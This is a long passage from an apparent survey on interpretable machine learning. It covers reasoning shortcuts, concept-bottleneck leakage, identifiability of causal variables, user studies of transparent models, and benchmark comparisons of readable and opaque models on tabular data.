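Extra data can help too. If the only training examples for addition are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network can get both right while reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. If we add a picture of two fives with the answer 10, a network that reads each digit separately has to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4 as well. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 means it also has to read 3 and 2 correctly.

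A theorem by Wang and colleagues, also discussed in the survey, covers learning from limited data. It applies when the same network reads each part of the input separately and when repeating one concept in every part gives a different answer for each concept. Addition meets the second condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on are all different. Exclusive-or doesn't, because 0, 0 and 1, 1 both give 0. When two digits are added, the error rate on concepts is at most proportional to the square root of the error rate on answers. Even with a constant of 1, this bound would allow a system that gets 1% of its sums wrong to misread 10% of the digits.

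Many tasks don't meet such conditions, so researchers have proposed various remedies:

| Remedy | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling concepts | People to label images | Combinations that nobody labelled |
| Adding rules | An expert who can see which concepts the rules confuse | Tasks whose rule is fixed, such as addition |
| Training on several tasks at once | Correct answers for every task | Confusions that fit all the tasks |
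| Labelling a few typical examples of each concept | Concepts whose examples look alike to the network | Concepts with no clear visual form |
| Making the network rebuild the image from its concepts | An extra network and fairly simple images | Swaps that keep every concept distinct |
| Reading each object separately | Objects that software can separate | Swaps such as 0 and 1 in exclusive-or |

Marconato and colleagues suggest training on both sums and products as a remedy, and say that only the intended reading of the digits then fits the examples (4, 5) and (3, 2). But a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 also gets both sums and both products right, so the remedy achieves less here than they say.

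Labelling the concepts is the most dependable remedy, but it can be very expensive. In the worst case people have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have about a million combinations. According to the survey, labelling prevented all shortcuts on the addition and shape tasks but not on the real dashcam images. A large pretrained model could supply the labels more cheaply, but such models sometimes misidentify even basic concepts.

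People can label fewer concepts if the system identifies the doubtful ones. Ordinary neuro-symbolic predictors can't, because they tend to be confident even when their concepts are wrong. The bears method trains five to ten networks to solve the same task with concepts that differ as much as possible, then averages their predictions. If some networks classify pedestrians as red lights and others do the reverse, the average is uncertain about both concepts. All the networks classify green lights the same way, so people can concentrate on labelling the other two.

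The problem gets worse if the system also has to learn its rules. A network can then combine wrong concepts with a wrong rule and still get every training answer right. Even correct concept labels don't guarantee that it will learn the right rule.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Concept bottleneck models make predictions in two learned stages. One network predicts concepts such as "black wings" from a photograph of a bird, and a second model, often a very simple one, predicts the species from those concepts. People have usually labelled the concepts in the training data. Users can overwrite a wrongly predicted concept, as in the models that Barbiero and colleagues describe.

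A concept can be labelled correctly and still carry extra information, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the model gives "black wings" a score of 0.95 for crows and 0.85 for blackbirds. Both scores count as yes, so the concept is accurate, but the second stage can use the difference to tell the birds apart. If a user changes a bird's score to 1, the second stage loses that information.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes how leakage could cause harm in medicine. In its example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so the model may learn to encode information about spread in the aggressiveness score. A doctor who corrects that score would then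 unknowingly change the information about spread that the model uses to recommend treatment.

The team measured leakage by comparing how much the true concept and the learned score each reveal about the answer:

leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

Here cᵢ is the true concept, ĉᵢ is the model's score for it, and y is the answer. H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is how much knowing the concept or the score reduces that uncertainty. If the true concept removes 30% of the uncertainty and the model's score removes 50%, the leakage is 0.2.

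A model can predict both concepts and answers accurately and still have the problem. On one set of simple shape images, Parisini and colleagues compared two models that got almost every concept and answer right. When they replaced all the predicted concepts with the true values, one model still did as well as a second stage trained on true concepts, but the other fell 67 percentage points short of that standard. On a small artificial data set, a model that was 99% accurate on both concepts and answers fell 30 points short in the same test. Across eight data sets, the correlation between the leakage score and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

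Giving the concept labels more weight in training reduced leakage but never eliminated it. Engineers can prevent leakage by training the two stages separately and rounding every concept to yes or no before passing it on, but this can make the answers less accurate.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) tested whether these models keep information that isn't on their concept list. In one experiment, the task was to name an object's shape, and the list left out the colours of the floor and walls, which were relevant to the answer. The bottleneck still removed 18% of the uncertainty about those colours beyond what the listed concepts explained, compared with 46% for an ordinary network. The bottleneck also removed 21% of the uncertainty about the orientation, which was irrelevant to the answer. On bird photographs, the bottleneck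 kept as much unlisted information as the ordinary network.

Almudévar and colleagues then added a training penalty for any information in a concept's score beyond the concept itself. At its strictest, the penalty removed all the unlisted information in the shape-image test, but accuracy fell from 100% to 30%. Accuracy fell much less where the listed concepts were more informative about the answer, from about 78% to 74% on birds and from 91% to 89% on animals. The team doesn't regard the drop as a failure, because the lost accuracy came from information that the concepts were never supposed to contain. In some of their tests, correcting several concepts in an ordinary bottleneck made its answers worse, while the stricter versions generally responded better to corrections.

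### A case for allowing some leakage

A model whose accuracy falls from 100% to 30% may be useless to a hospital, even if its concepts mean what their names say. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that concept lists are nearly always incomplete in practice, so an accurate model needs a way to use information that isn't on the list. The paper considers leakage benign if it supplies this missing information but leaves each listed concept in a known place, where a user can change it without changing the rest.

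To test this, Espinosa Zarlenga trained bird-identification models that had only 22 named concepts. One model also had 500 unnamed variables. Its training penalized wrong answers when all 22 concepts were set to their true values, which encouraged it to use the concepts and not just the unnamed variables. It identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a bottleneck without leakage, and predicted the concepts almost as well as the bottleneck did.

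Correcting concepts by hand also improved the leaky model's answers. This depended on the training penalty, because without it several kinds of leaky model hardly responded to corrections. The penalty even worked on an ordinary network that was never directly trained to predict concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga set 22 of the network's units to the true concept values during training. The units came to track the concepts fairly well, and the network responded to corrections.

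Espinosa Zarlenga also compared which variables mattered most for identifying each species. With the penalty, the leaky model shared on average 4.3 of its top five variables with the model without leakage. Without the penalty, it shared only 2.0. Two training runs of the model without leakage shared 4.5.

This is good evidence that leakage need not prevent people from correcting a model, but weaker evidence that people can find the model's faults before use. The leaky model's extra 26 percentage points come from information that nobody has named. If a bank's model had 500 unnamed variables, some might carry an applicant's race, and an auditor who read only the named concepts would not know. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that models can learn misleading or unfair correlations this way, but argues that the concern applies to deep networks in general. That is true, but it means that a bottleneck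 with benign leakage shares the weakness it was supposed to avoid. Espinosa Zarlenga's best reply is that when the concepts don't cover the task, a model without leakage gives an equally partial account of it and makes more mistakes.

### Recovering causal variables from data

In all these experiments, people supplied the list of concepts. Researchers in causal representation learning instead try to recover the variables, and the causal links between them, from raw data. A variable is identifiable if the data and stated assumptions leave only one possibility for it, apart from harmless relabelling.

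Data alone are often not enough to identify the real causes. Suppose temperature and humidity vary independently, on scales chosen so that both follow the same bell curve around zero. An engineer sees only two readings, temperature plus humidity and temperature minus humidity. These readings are also independent and follow bell curves, so the data can't rule out that the sum and difference are the real causes and that temperature and humidity are just combinations of them.

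An assumption about the shape of the data can settle this. If temperature and humidity are spread evenly between −1 and 1 instead, the readings are no longer independent, because when the sum is close to 2, the difference must be close to 0. An engineer can then recover the two original variables by assuming that they are independent and that each reading is a fixed weighted sum of them.

The assumption of fixed weights is essential. If we spread points evenly over a square and then twist those inside a circle, turning the ones near the centre further than the ones near the edge, the points still cover the square evenly. Their new coordinates are therefore still independent, but inside the circle each new coordinate depends on both old ones. If the readings may combine the causes in any way, we can't use independence to tell the two descriptions apart.

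Causes often affect each other, so it is also strange to assume they are independent. Interventions can replace this assumption. If the engineer holds humidity fixed, the two readings rise and fall together, and only temperature can be responsible. If the engineer holds temperature fixed, one reading rises whenever the other falls. The engineer then knows how each variable affects the readings, even if the data follow bell curves and temperature influences humidity. The engineer can also test for that influence by holding temperature at several levels and checking whether the average humidity changes.

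Even then, the data don't supply the two variables' names, order or units, and either variable could have its sign reversed. If the readings combine the causes in more complicated ways, the engineer can usually, at best, recover each variable up to some reversible change of scale. Someone who knows that the intervention was a thermostat can name the variable it controls, but that knowledge comes from outside the data.

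At this stage, a few labelled examples are enough to match each variable to a concept and name it. Marconato and colleagues warn that this works on a neuro-symbolic predictor only if its network has already separated the true concepts, so that the concepts it outputs differ from them only in order and scale. They consider this unlikely to happen by chance. Renaming can fix a network that consistently swaps 0 and 1, but not one that outputs the same concept for a pedestrian and a red light.

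### Variables that people measure directly

Shortcuts and leakage both arise because training decides what a concept variable responds to. But in a model that predicts heart disease from age and blood pressure, age comes from a date of birth and blood pressure from a cuff. Training can change how much weight the model gives these numbers but not where they come from. The formula for counting shortcuts therefore gives zero for any rule and any data, because the only mapping available leaves every variable unchanged. Marconato and colleagues similarly observe that most neuro-symbolic work on systems that learn by trial and error gives them symbols as inputs, so they have no grounding to learn.

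Measured variables can still be wrong. A blood pressure cuff that is too small gives readings that are too high. But a nurse can check the reading with another cuff without knowing anything about the model, and training the model doesn't make the error larger, even if a larger error would improve the model's answers. A model can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct measurement, as the pneumonia model did with asthma.

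The poor concept scores in rsbench are therefore evidence against trusting the name of a learned variable, even when a readable rule uses it and the answers are right, but not against trusting a decision tree that uses a patient's age. Many practical systems use both learned and measured variables. If a hospital adds "tumour visible on scan" to its heart disease model and a neural network fills in the value, the staff need to test that variable against scans that doctors have labelled, including scans from other machines and other hospitals. Age and blood pressure need only the usual measurement checks.

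## Experiments on people using transparent models

Even if every variable in a model is accurately named, a readable format makes the model safer only if readers notice the model's faults. Most experiments with human participants have instead measured whether people can predict the model's output, which is easier. Someone can predict the output well without being able to tell when it is wrong.

Take this formula for the price of an apartment on the Upper West Side of New York:

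price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, the formula gives $1,516,000. Anyone with a calculator can work this out, but a person has to know that a third bathroom adds little to the price of a one-bedroom apartment to see that the figure is too high, and they can't learn that from the formula.

### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

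Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used this formula in four randomised experiments with 3,800 lay participants. Some participants used the two-input model above, and others used a model with eight inputs, including the number of bedrooms and the distance from the subway. Half of each group saw their model's formula, and the other half used the model as a black box. Everyone could see all eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so only the presentation differed.

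In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-input formula were much better than the rest at guessing the prediction, by about 0.9 standard deviations, judging by the reported test statistics. People who saw the eight-input formula were the worst at it, so seeing the formula didn't help them guess its predictions.

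People who saw the simple formula didn't follow the model's advice more closely than people who saw the eight-input black box. On ordinary apartments, people would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's estimates.

The experiment used the three-bathroom apartment to test whether people could catch a large mistake by the model. Participants who saw the model's formula corrected its price less than participants who had a black box. For another unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with any kind of model estimated the price less accurately than people with no model.

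The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, had much the same results. The harm from seeing the formula was fairly small, roughly 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second.

The effect didn't appear in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people estimated every price before they heard about the model. The team suspected that making their own estimates had made people look properly at each apartment, while in the earlier experiments a screen full of numbers had distracted them from the bathrooms. They tested this on another 800 people by warning some of them that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula again corrected the model less, by almost 0.4 standard deviations. With the warning, people corrected it more, and the formula made no difference for one odd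 apartment and no statistically significant difference for the other. Muehlhauser was right to ask how much transparency depends on the interface, since one line of text removed most of the problem here.

Another risk is that people who learn a model well may also learn its mistakes. In a pilot study, people who had worked with the two-input formula started to give estimates close to the model's before they had seen its prediction, apparently because they had learned how much it added to the price for a bathroom.

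The strongest evidence in favour of readable models comes from how the team designed the test. They needed apartments that the model would misprice, so they read the formula, saw that it added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, and made up an apartment with three bathrooms. They write that this would have been harder with a black box. The formula therefore helped the researchers find weaknesses in the model, even though it hindered the people who were using it to price one apartment after another.

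Another experiment suggests that predicting a model and judging it are different skills. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) tested whether people could use lists of the most important inputs to tell which of two models was more accurate. The number of inputs listed had no detectable effect, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants had found a visible formula much easier to predict when it had fewer inputs.

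### Rule sets, trees and tables

Other researchers have varied the size and layout of readable models. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used sets of rules for recommending meals or medicines to fictional aliens. A rule might recommend dairy or vegetables for an alien who is calm. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or work out whether changing one fact about the alien would make a difference. The team recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of 367, having excluded the others mostly for failing the practice questions.

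| Change | Extra time, medicines | Extra time, meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line of rules | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more term in each line's output | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more intermediate concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out each time | 13.0 seconds | 7.9 seconds |
| Asking "what if" instead of asking for a prediction | 21.0 seconds | 13.7 seconds |

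Going from two lines to ten added only eight or nine seconds. None of the changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy, probably because the team had told people to put accuracy before speed. In pilot studies with time pressure, people made many more mistakes. Even without time pressure, the "what if" questions were harder than predictions. In the experiment on size, the odds of answering one correctly were about a fifth to a quarter of the odds of a correct prediction.

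Named concepts slowed people down, which Lage and colleagues hadn't expected. Participants had to find the definition of a concept and then the rule that used it, which may take longer than reading one long line. This is a minor concern for designs that rely on named concepts, such as concept bottlenecks. But the concepts in the experiment were new to the participants, and Lage and colleagues think familiarity might matter.

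Layout also affects how easily people can use a model. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision trees and two kinds of rules with decision tables, which set out combinations of conditions and their outcomes in a grid. Business students who had never used any of these formats were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables. A table and a tree can represent exactly the same decisions, so a model's logic alone doesn't determine how readable it is.

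People also work faster with shorter models when an algorithm has learned the rules. In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), 70 students read rules learned from credit card data and used them to make two predictions. They took less than half as long with rules from the method that produced the most compact ones as with rules from two older methods.

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, asked 69 people 98 questions about decision trees, and 52 of them answered every question. The trees had 3 to 11 end points. How far down the tree people had to go to answer a question mattered most, and the number of end points mattered less. Accuracy began to fall on questions that took longer than about ten seconds.

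People could use these small trees almost perfectly, classifying 98% of cases correctly. They did much worse when they had to find something unusual in a tree, such as a bird that isn't airborne, and got only 73% of those questions right. This is the task most like looking for a fault, and experience helped a lot:

| Task | Students | Data-mining experts |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a classification | 83% | 96% |
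| Finding something unusual | 64% | 89% |

The respondents also compared a tree with meaningful names to one with random names. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the meaningful names 1.5 points more comprehensible on average. One would expect this from the renamed pavement model, but the ratings are only opinions about how easy the trees are to read. The team didn't test whether the names helped anybody find a mistake.

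### Bayesian networks and causal diagrams

When people learn that one possible cause of an event was present, they tend to lower their estimates of how likely the other causes are, but by less than they should, according to *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020). For example, someone who sees wet grass and learns that the sprinkler was on might still overestimate the chance that it rained. A person who checks a Bayesian network against intuition might therefore reject a correct answer.

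Software can do the calculation, but people need training to use it. Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, gave 59 people three difficult problems, with two and a half hours for each. About half first spent up to three and a half hours learning to use a program that guides people through building a Bayesian network. In the program, they listed the variables, drew the arrows, entered the probabilities and queried the network. The others had only general training in reasoning about probability, and wrote their answers in a blank document.

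The group with the program scored 48% on the questions that the problems explicitly asked, compared with 20% for the others. This is a very large effect, 1.6 times the standard deviation of the untrained group, but people with the program still got less than half of the marks.

*Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) found that teams using a version of the same program beat individuals without it by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations. The comparison can't separate the benefit of the networks from that of teamwork, and about half of the 256 participants dropped out.

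Korb and colleagues compare a Bayesian network to a calculator because it combines people's beliefs correctly whether or not those beliefs are true. The problems in their experiment supplied the probabilities, so participants didn't have to judge whether any were wrong. Both experiments are good evidence that people can learn to reason with a network they build. Neither tested whether people can find a false number or a missing arrow in a network somebody else built, which an auditor has to do.

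A causal explanation can help people reason about probabilities without software. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* describes an experiment by Krynski and Tenenbaum on interpreting a positive mammogram. When participants read that harmless cysts can cause false positives, the share who reasoned correctly rose from 16% to 42%. In later studies, causal information sometimes made people's errors smaller but didn't reliably lead them to the right answer.

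A causal diagram can make everyday decisions worse. In *How causal information affects decisions*, 88.8% of participants chose the right action with no extra information, compared with 80.1% with a causal diagram and 82.7% with the same kind of information as text. Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) note in *Causal information changes how we reason* that people use causal information well when a system is new to them but have trouble in familiar areas such as health and personal finance.

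This result casts some doubt on the idea that experts will spot errors in a causal model, because experts are familiar with the subject. However, the participants were asked to choose what to do, not to check the diagram. A doctor might make worse decisions with a diagram than without it and still be right that one of its arrows is wrong.

Few researchers have studied how well people follow the reasoning of a Bayesian network they didn't build. *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (2024) identified only one earlier study dedicated to evaluating explanations of this reasoning. It asked 25 people who worked in computing and engineering to rate explanations written in words. Only two were experienced users of Bayesian networks, and seven had never heard of them. Ratings also don't show whether a clear explanation would help someone find a fault or only make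 them more comfortable with the answer.

### Black boxes with explanations

The main alternative to a readable model is a black box with a separate method that explains its outputs. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) measured how much information such explanations contain. It scored models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The black box scored 0.917, a readable model that adds up a separate effect for each input scored 0.900, and a predictor built only from explanations of the black box scored 0.895. On these data, choosing the black box would improve predictions slightly, and its explanations would be nearly as informative as the readable model.

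But a computer used those explanations, and people may use them differently. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Bansal and colleagues with over 1,500 participants. People were more likely to accept a recommendation when they saw an explanation with it, even if the recommendation was wrong. Lage and colleagues cite a similar result from medicine, where very detailed explanations from a system that advises clinicians made them trust it more but also rely on it too much. With short explanations or none, they trusted the system less but didn't over-rely on it.

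These results resemble those of the apartment experiments, in which people who saw more of the model's workings corrected it less. They come from studies that didn't compare explained black boxes with readable models, so they don't show which is safer.

*Rules or Weights?* (2026), one of the larger recent experiments, showed 340 participants how much weight a model gave each input, the rules of a decision tree, or both. Each participant answered about 80 questions, predicting the model's decisions and reasoning about what would happen if the inputs changed. The paper's introduction mentions finance, law and healthcare, but the tasks were about the quality of wine and whether mushrooms were edible. To learn whether readable models are safer, researchers would need to give doctors or lenders a readable model and an equally accurate black box with explanations, plant the same faults in both,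 and count how many faults the doctors or lenders find in each.

### From lay participants to expert auditors

The apartment experiments probably apply more to loan officers than to auditors. Much like the participants, a loan officer who handles dozens of applications a day sees one case at a time, has little time for each and usually expects the model to be right. Showing the officer the model's formula may draw attention away from something odd in the application. An experienced officer might notice it anyway, but that would need to be tested.

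Lay experiments may well underestimate what an auditor can do, because an auditor expects to find faults, can spend weeks on one model and can make up cases to test it, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did. In the study by Piltaver and colleagues, experts had their biggest lead, 25 percentage points, on the task most like an audit. But they were experts in decision trees, and recognising a fault can also take knowledge of the subject. Medical experts, for example, noticed what was wrong with how the pneumonia model handled asthma. Lage and colleagues deliberately ruled out that kind of knowledge by making their tasks about invented aliens, so no participant could object that a rule was absurd. They left the link between their tasks and finding errors to future work.

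Experts also face much larger models. An auditor who needs ten seconds to check whether two rules conflict could check all 45 pairs in a ten-rule model in seven and a half minutes, but the 499,500 pairs in a thousand-rule model would take almost 1,400 hours. The auditor would have to leave the search to a computer, and how fast it runs would depend on the model's format. None of the experiments with rules or trees went beyond a few dozen conditions, so they don't show at what size a skilled reader with good software would start to miss things.

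The participants also never had to doubt what a variable stood for. The listed number of bathrooms was always correct, and the researchers specified the aliens' moods. The results therefore don't show how often people would notice that a learned concept has the wrong meaning, as in a reasoning shortcut.

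## Benchmarks of accuracy as tasks grow

If a readable model makes more mistakes than an opaque one, its users have to give up some accuracy to get its safety benefits. A hospital might accept a slightly less accurate model that its doctors can check. A company that competes on accuracy may choose the opaque model instead, and then it gets none of the readable model's safety benefits.

### Rudin's case against the trade-off

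Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people can often use an interpretable model without losing accuracy. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of black boxes with explanations attached. Her claim mainly concerns data whose inputs already have a clear meaning, such as a person's age or number of past arrests. On such data, she says, deep networks and large groups of decision trees often do no better than short rule lists or simple linear formulas.

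One example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. From data on a county in Florida, an algorithm called CORELS learned just three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

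The list predicts no arrest for everyone else, and it produces false positives and false negatives about as often as COMPAS. This suggests that the more than 100 extra factors in COMPAS didn't improve its accuracy. The comparison doesn't test deep learning, though, because COMPAS isn't a deep network. Experts designed it, and it is a black box only because its owner keeps it secret.

Short models also give staff fewer chances to make clerical errors, which Rudin says are common in COMPAS forms. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

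A 2018 contest came closer to a direct test. The credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black-box model that predicted who would fail to repay a loan, and then to explain it. Rudin and colleagues instead submitted an additive model, which scores each input separately and adds up the scores. It won a prize, and Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on FICO's data.

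Reading a model can help people make it more accurate. Rudin once worked with New York's power company to predict which manholes would catch fire or explode. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. But Rudin recalls in Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI’s Black Boxes* that the company's staff read one of the models and objected that it shouldn't include the number of neutral cables. They were right, and the cause was a flaw in the database. The experiments on lay participants didn't test whether people who know the subject can find faults this way.

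It takes more computation to find a model that is both short and accurate. CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises this sum:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worthwhile only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Older methods add one condition at a time and may use 200 conditions when 5 would be enough. CORELS found the best possible list for the Florida data in under a minute. A related algorithm, RiskSLIM, builds scoring systems that a person can use by adding up a few whole-number points. Its model of arrests within three years of release adds a point for people released before age 25 and subtracts one for those released at 40 or older. The possible totals correspond to risks from 11.9% to 95.3%.

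Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more effort and expertise to build, and that companies make money by keeping models secret. Rudin therefore suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would only require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The stricter rule's effect would depend on how often equally accurate alternatives exist.

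### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

Rudin's theoretical argument starts from the fact that many different models often predict almost equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people describe the same crimes in entirely different ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models of a given type whose error on the training data is close to the lowest possible:

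Rashomon set = {f : error(f) ≤ error(best model) + θ}

If θ is 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best.

The argument is that a large set of models that fit the data well probably contains a simple one. If a complicated, wiggly curve fits the data well and every curve close to it is also in the set, some of those curves will be smoother, and one may be simple enough to interpret. This holds only if simple models can closely approximate complicated ones. Even then, the simple model may be hard to find, because the search can be NP-hard.

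Noise makes the Rashomon set larger. Suppose that a complicated model correctly identifies everyone's more likely outcome, and a simple one does so for 90% of people. If outcomes always followed these tendencies, the complicated model would never be wrong, and the simple one would be wrong 10% of the time. Now suppose that chance reverses the outcome for 30% of people, perhaps because someone unexpectedly finds a job. The complicated model is then wrong 30% of the time. The simple model is wrong 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34% of the time, so the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to four. With θ = 0.05, the simple model is now in the Rashomon set.

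Noise also makes the remaining gap harder to see, because with 500 test cases, luck alone typically shifts each of these error rates by about two percentage points. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how analysts tend to switch to a simpler type of model when noise makes models do worse on new data than on their training data. Good models make up a larger share of this simpler type, which the paper proves for decision trees under certain assumptions and observes on 19 data sets.

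The source of the noise matters for safety. If chance really decides many outcomes, the simple model in the example makes only four more mistakes per hundred people. But if the outcomes are predictable and clerks recorded 30% of them wrongly, the simple model makes ten more mistakes per hundred, although the test data show a difference of only four.

Models with equal accuracy can also make different decisions about the same person. Two models that are each wrong 30% of the time could disagree about as many as 60% of people. Analysts can choose a readable or fair model from among them, but someone it rejects may ask why the analysts didn't choose another.

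In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) uses noise to explain where deep learning succeeds. The correct label for a photograph of a chair is always "chair", so image recognition has little noise, and complex networks dominate it. Rudin thinks they "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems because they can't. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that most real tabular datasets seem to have large Rashomon sets, though cases with tiny sets are easy to construct.

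### Current results on tables of data

Early comparisons supported Rudin. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by Hand, published more than 15 years earlier, that simple models often had over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of data sets.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a more recent benchmark, ranks models by how often they beat each other on 51 tables selected from 1,053. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means that a model should win ten comparisons for every one it loses. In the first results, boosted trees, which combine many small trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, were still competitive. The best neural networks equalled or beat them when the team tuned the networks and combined several versions of each.

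Tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance to handle any table, were already ahead on small tables and now rank first overall. The best known is TabPFN. Its developers train it on artificial tables generated from randomly constructed causal models, according to *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026). It then makes predictions about a new table without changing its weights. So a model trained entirely on data from causal models can itself be an opaque network, in this case one with 220 million parameters.

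Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) gives the ratings as of September 2026. The last column estimates how much each model would gain if users could switch to the best model for every table.

| Model | Elo rating | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 with extra computation | 1,910 | 4.8% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,866 | 7.0% |
| RealMLP, a more conventional neural network | 1,474 | 14.3% |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | 1,404 | 16.4% |
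| XGBoost, boosted trees | 1,352 | 17.1% |

The last three rows show tuned models that each combine several versions. Even so, the ratings imply that TabPFN-3.5 beats LightGBM about 93% of the time. This contradicts the claim that neural networks can't make a dent on ordinary tables, if making a dent means winning consistently.

An Elo rating doesn't show how large the wins are, so a model that is better by a thousandth on every table would have a huge rating. The possible gain can also exaggerate small differences on tables where models are already nearly perfect. On eight medical tables in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the scores of XGBoost and TabPFN-3 (the previous version) never differed by more than 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. TabPFN-3 was ahead on diabetes, by 0.842 to 0.828, while XGBoost won on both sets of intensive-care records, by 0.819 to 0.792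 and 0.792 to 0.759. Rudin's theory predicts small differences like these on noisy data.

Many of these tests also use new cases that resemble the training data. In another benchmark, the test cases may come from a hospital outside the training data or from a later period. Prior Labs reports that tuned conventional neural networks still do best on that benchmark's tables and on very large tables, though by a smaller margin than before.

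Boosted trees aren't readable either, and the current Prior Labs tables don't include additive or linear models. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) compared several kinds of readable model with XGBoost and a neural network on six tabular datasets. The results below show error for the first three datasets (lower is better) and AUC for the other three (higher is better).

| Data | Linear | Single tree | Additive | Additive with pairs | 15 simple shapes | Better of the two opaque models |
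|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.550 | 0.462 | 0.589 | 0.469 |
| Bike rentals | 141.9 | 58.6 | 99.8 | 49.4 | 66.0 | 40.6 |
| Wine quality | 0.755 | 0.821 | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.721 | 0.633 |
| Titanic survival | 0.855 | 0.731 | 0.857 | 0.865 | 0.869 | 0.852 |
| High income | 0.907 | 0.749 | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.928 |
| Diabetes | 0.825 | 0.656 | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.824 | 0.824 |

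On the three yes-or-no questions at the bottom, additive models did at least as well as the opaque ones. On diabetes, even a linear model matched or beat the opaque ones. The single tree did badly, but Koike built it with an old method at its default settings. Rudin objects to judging trees by such methods, because newer algorithms search directly for the best small tree.

A simple additive model can't represent bike rentals that follow different daily patterns on working days and Sundays. Suppose a city rents 100 bikes at 8 a.m. and 40 at noon on a working day, but 20 at 8 a.m. and 100 at noon on a Sunday. An additive model has a single curve for the time of day, which it shifts up or down for Sundays, so if the curve falls between 8 a.m. and noon, it falls on both days. A curve for each pair of inputs fixes this, and it halved the error in Koike's test. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with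 Localised Architectures* (2026) states more generally that additive models lose accuracy when the answer depends on combinations of many inputs.

Koike found that the curves and contour maps in the additive models with pairs are so irregular that people can't meaningfully interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike's own method allows just 15 shapes, each with a single peak or valley. This restriction made little difference on the yes-or-no questions, but the error was about 27% higher on house prices and a third higher on bike rentals. Making the models readable therefore reduced accuracy on these two tables, and we would miss that loss if we counted every additive model as readable.

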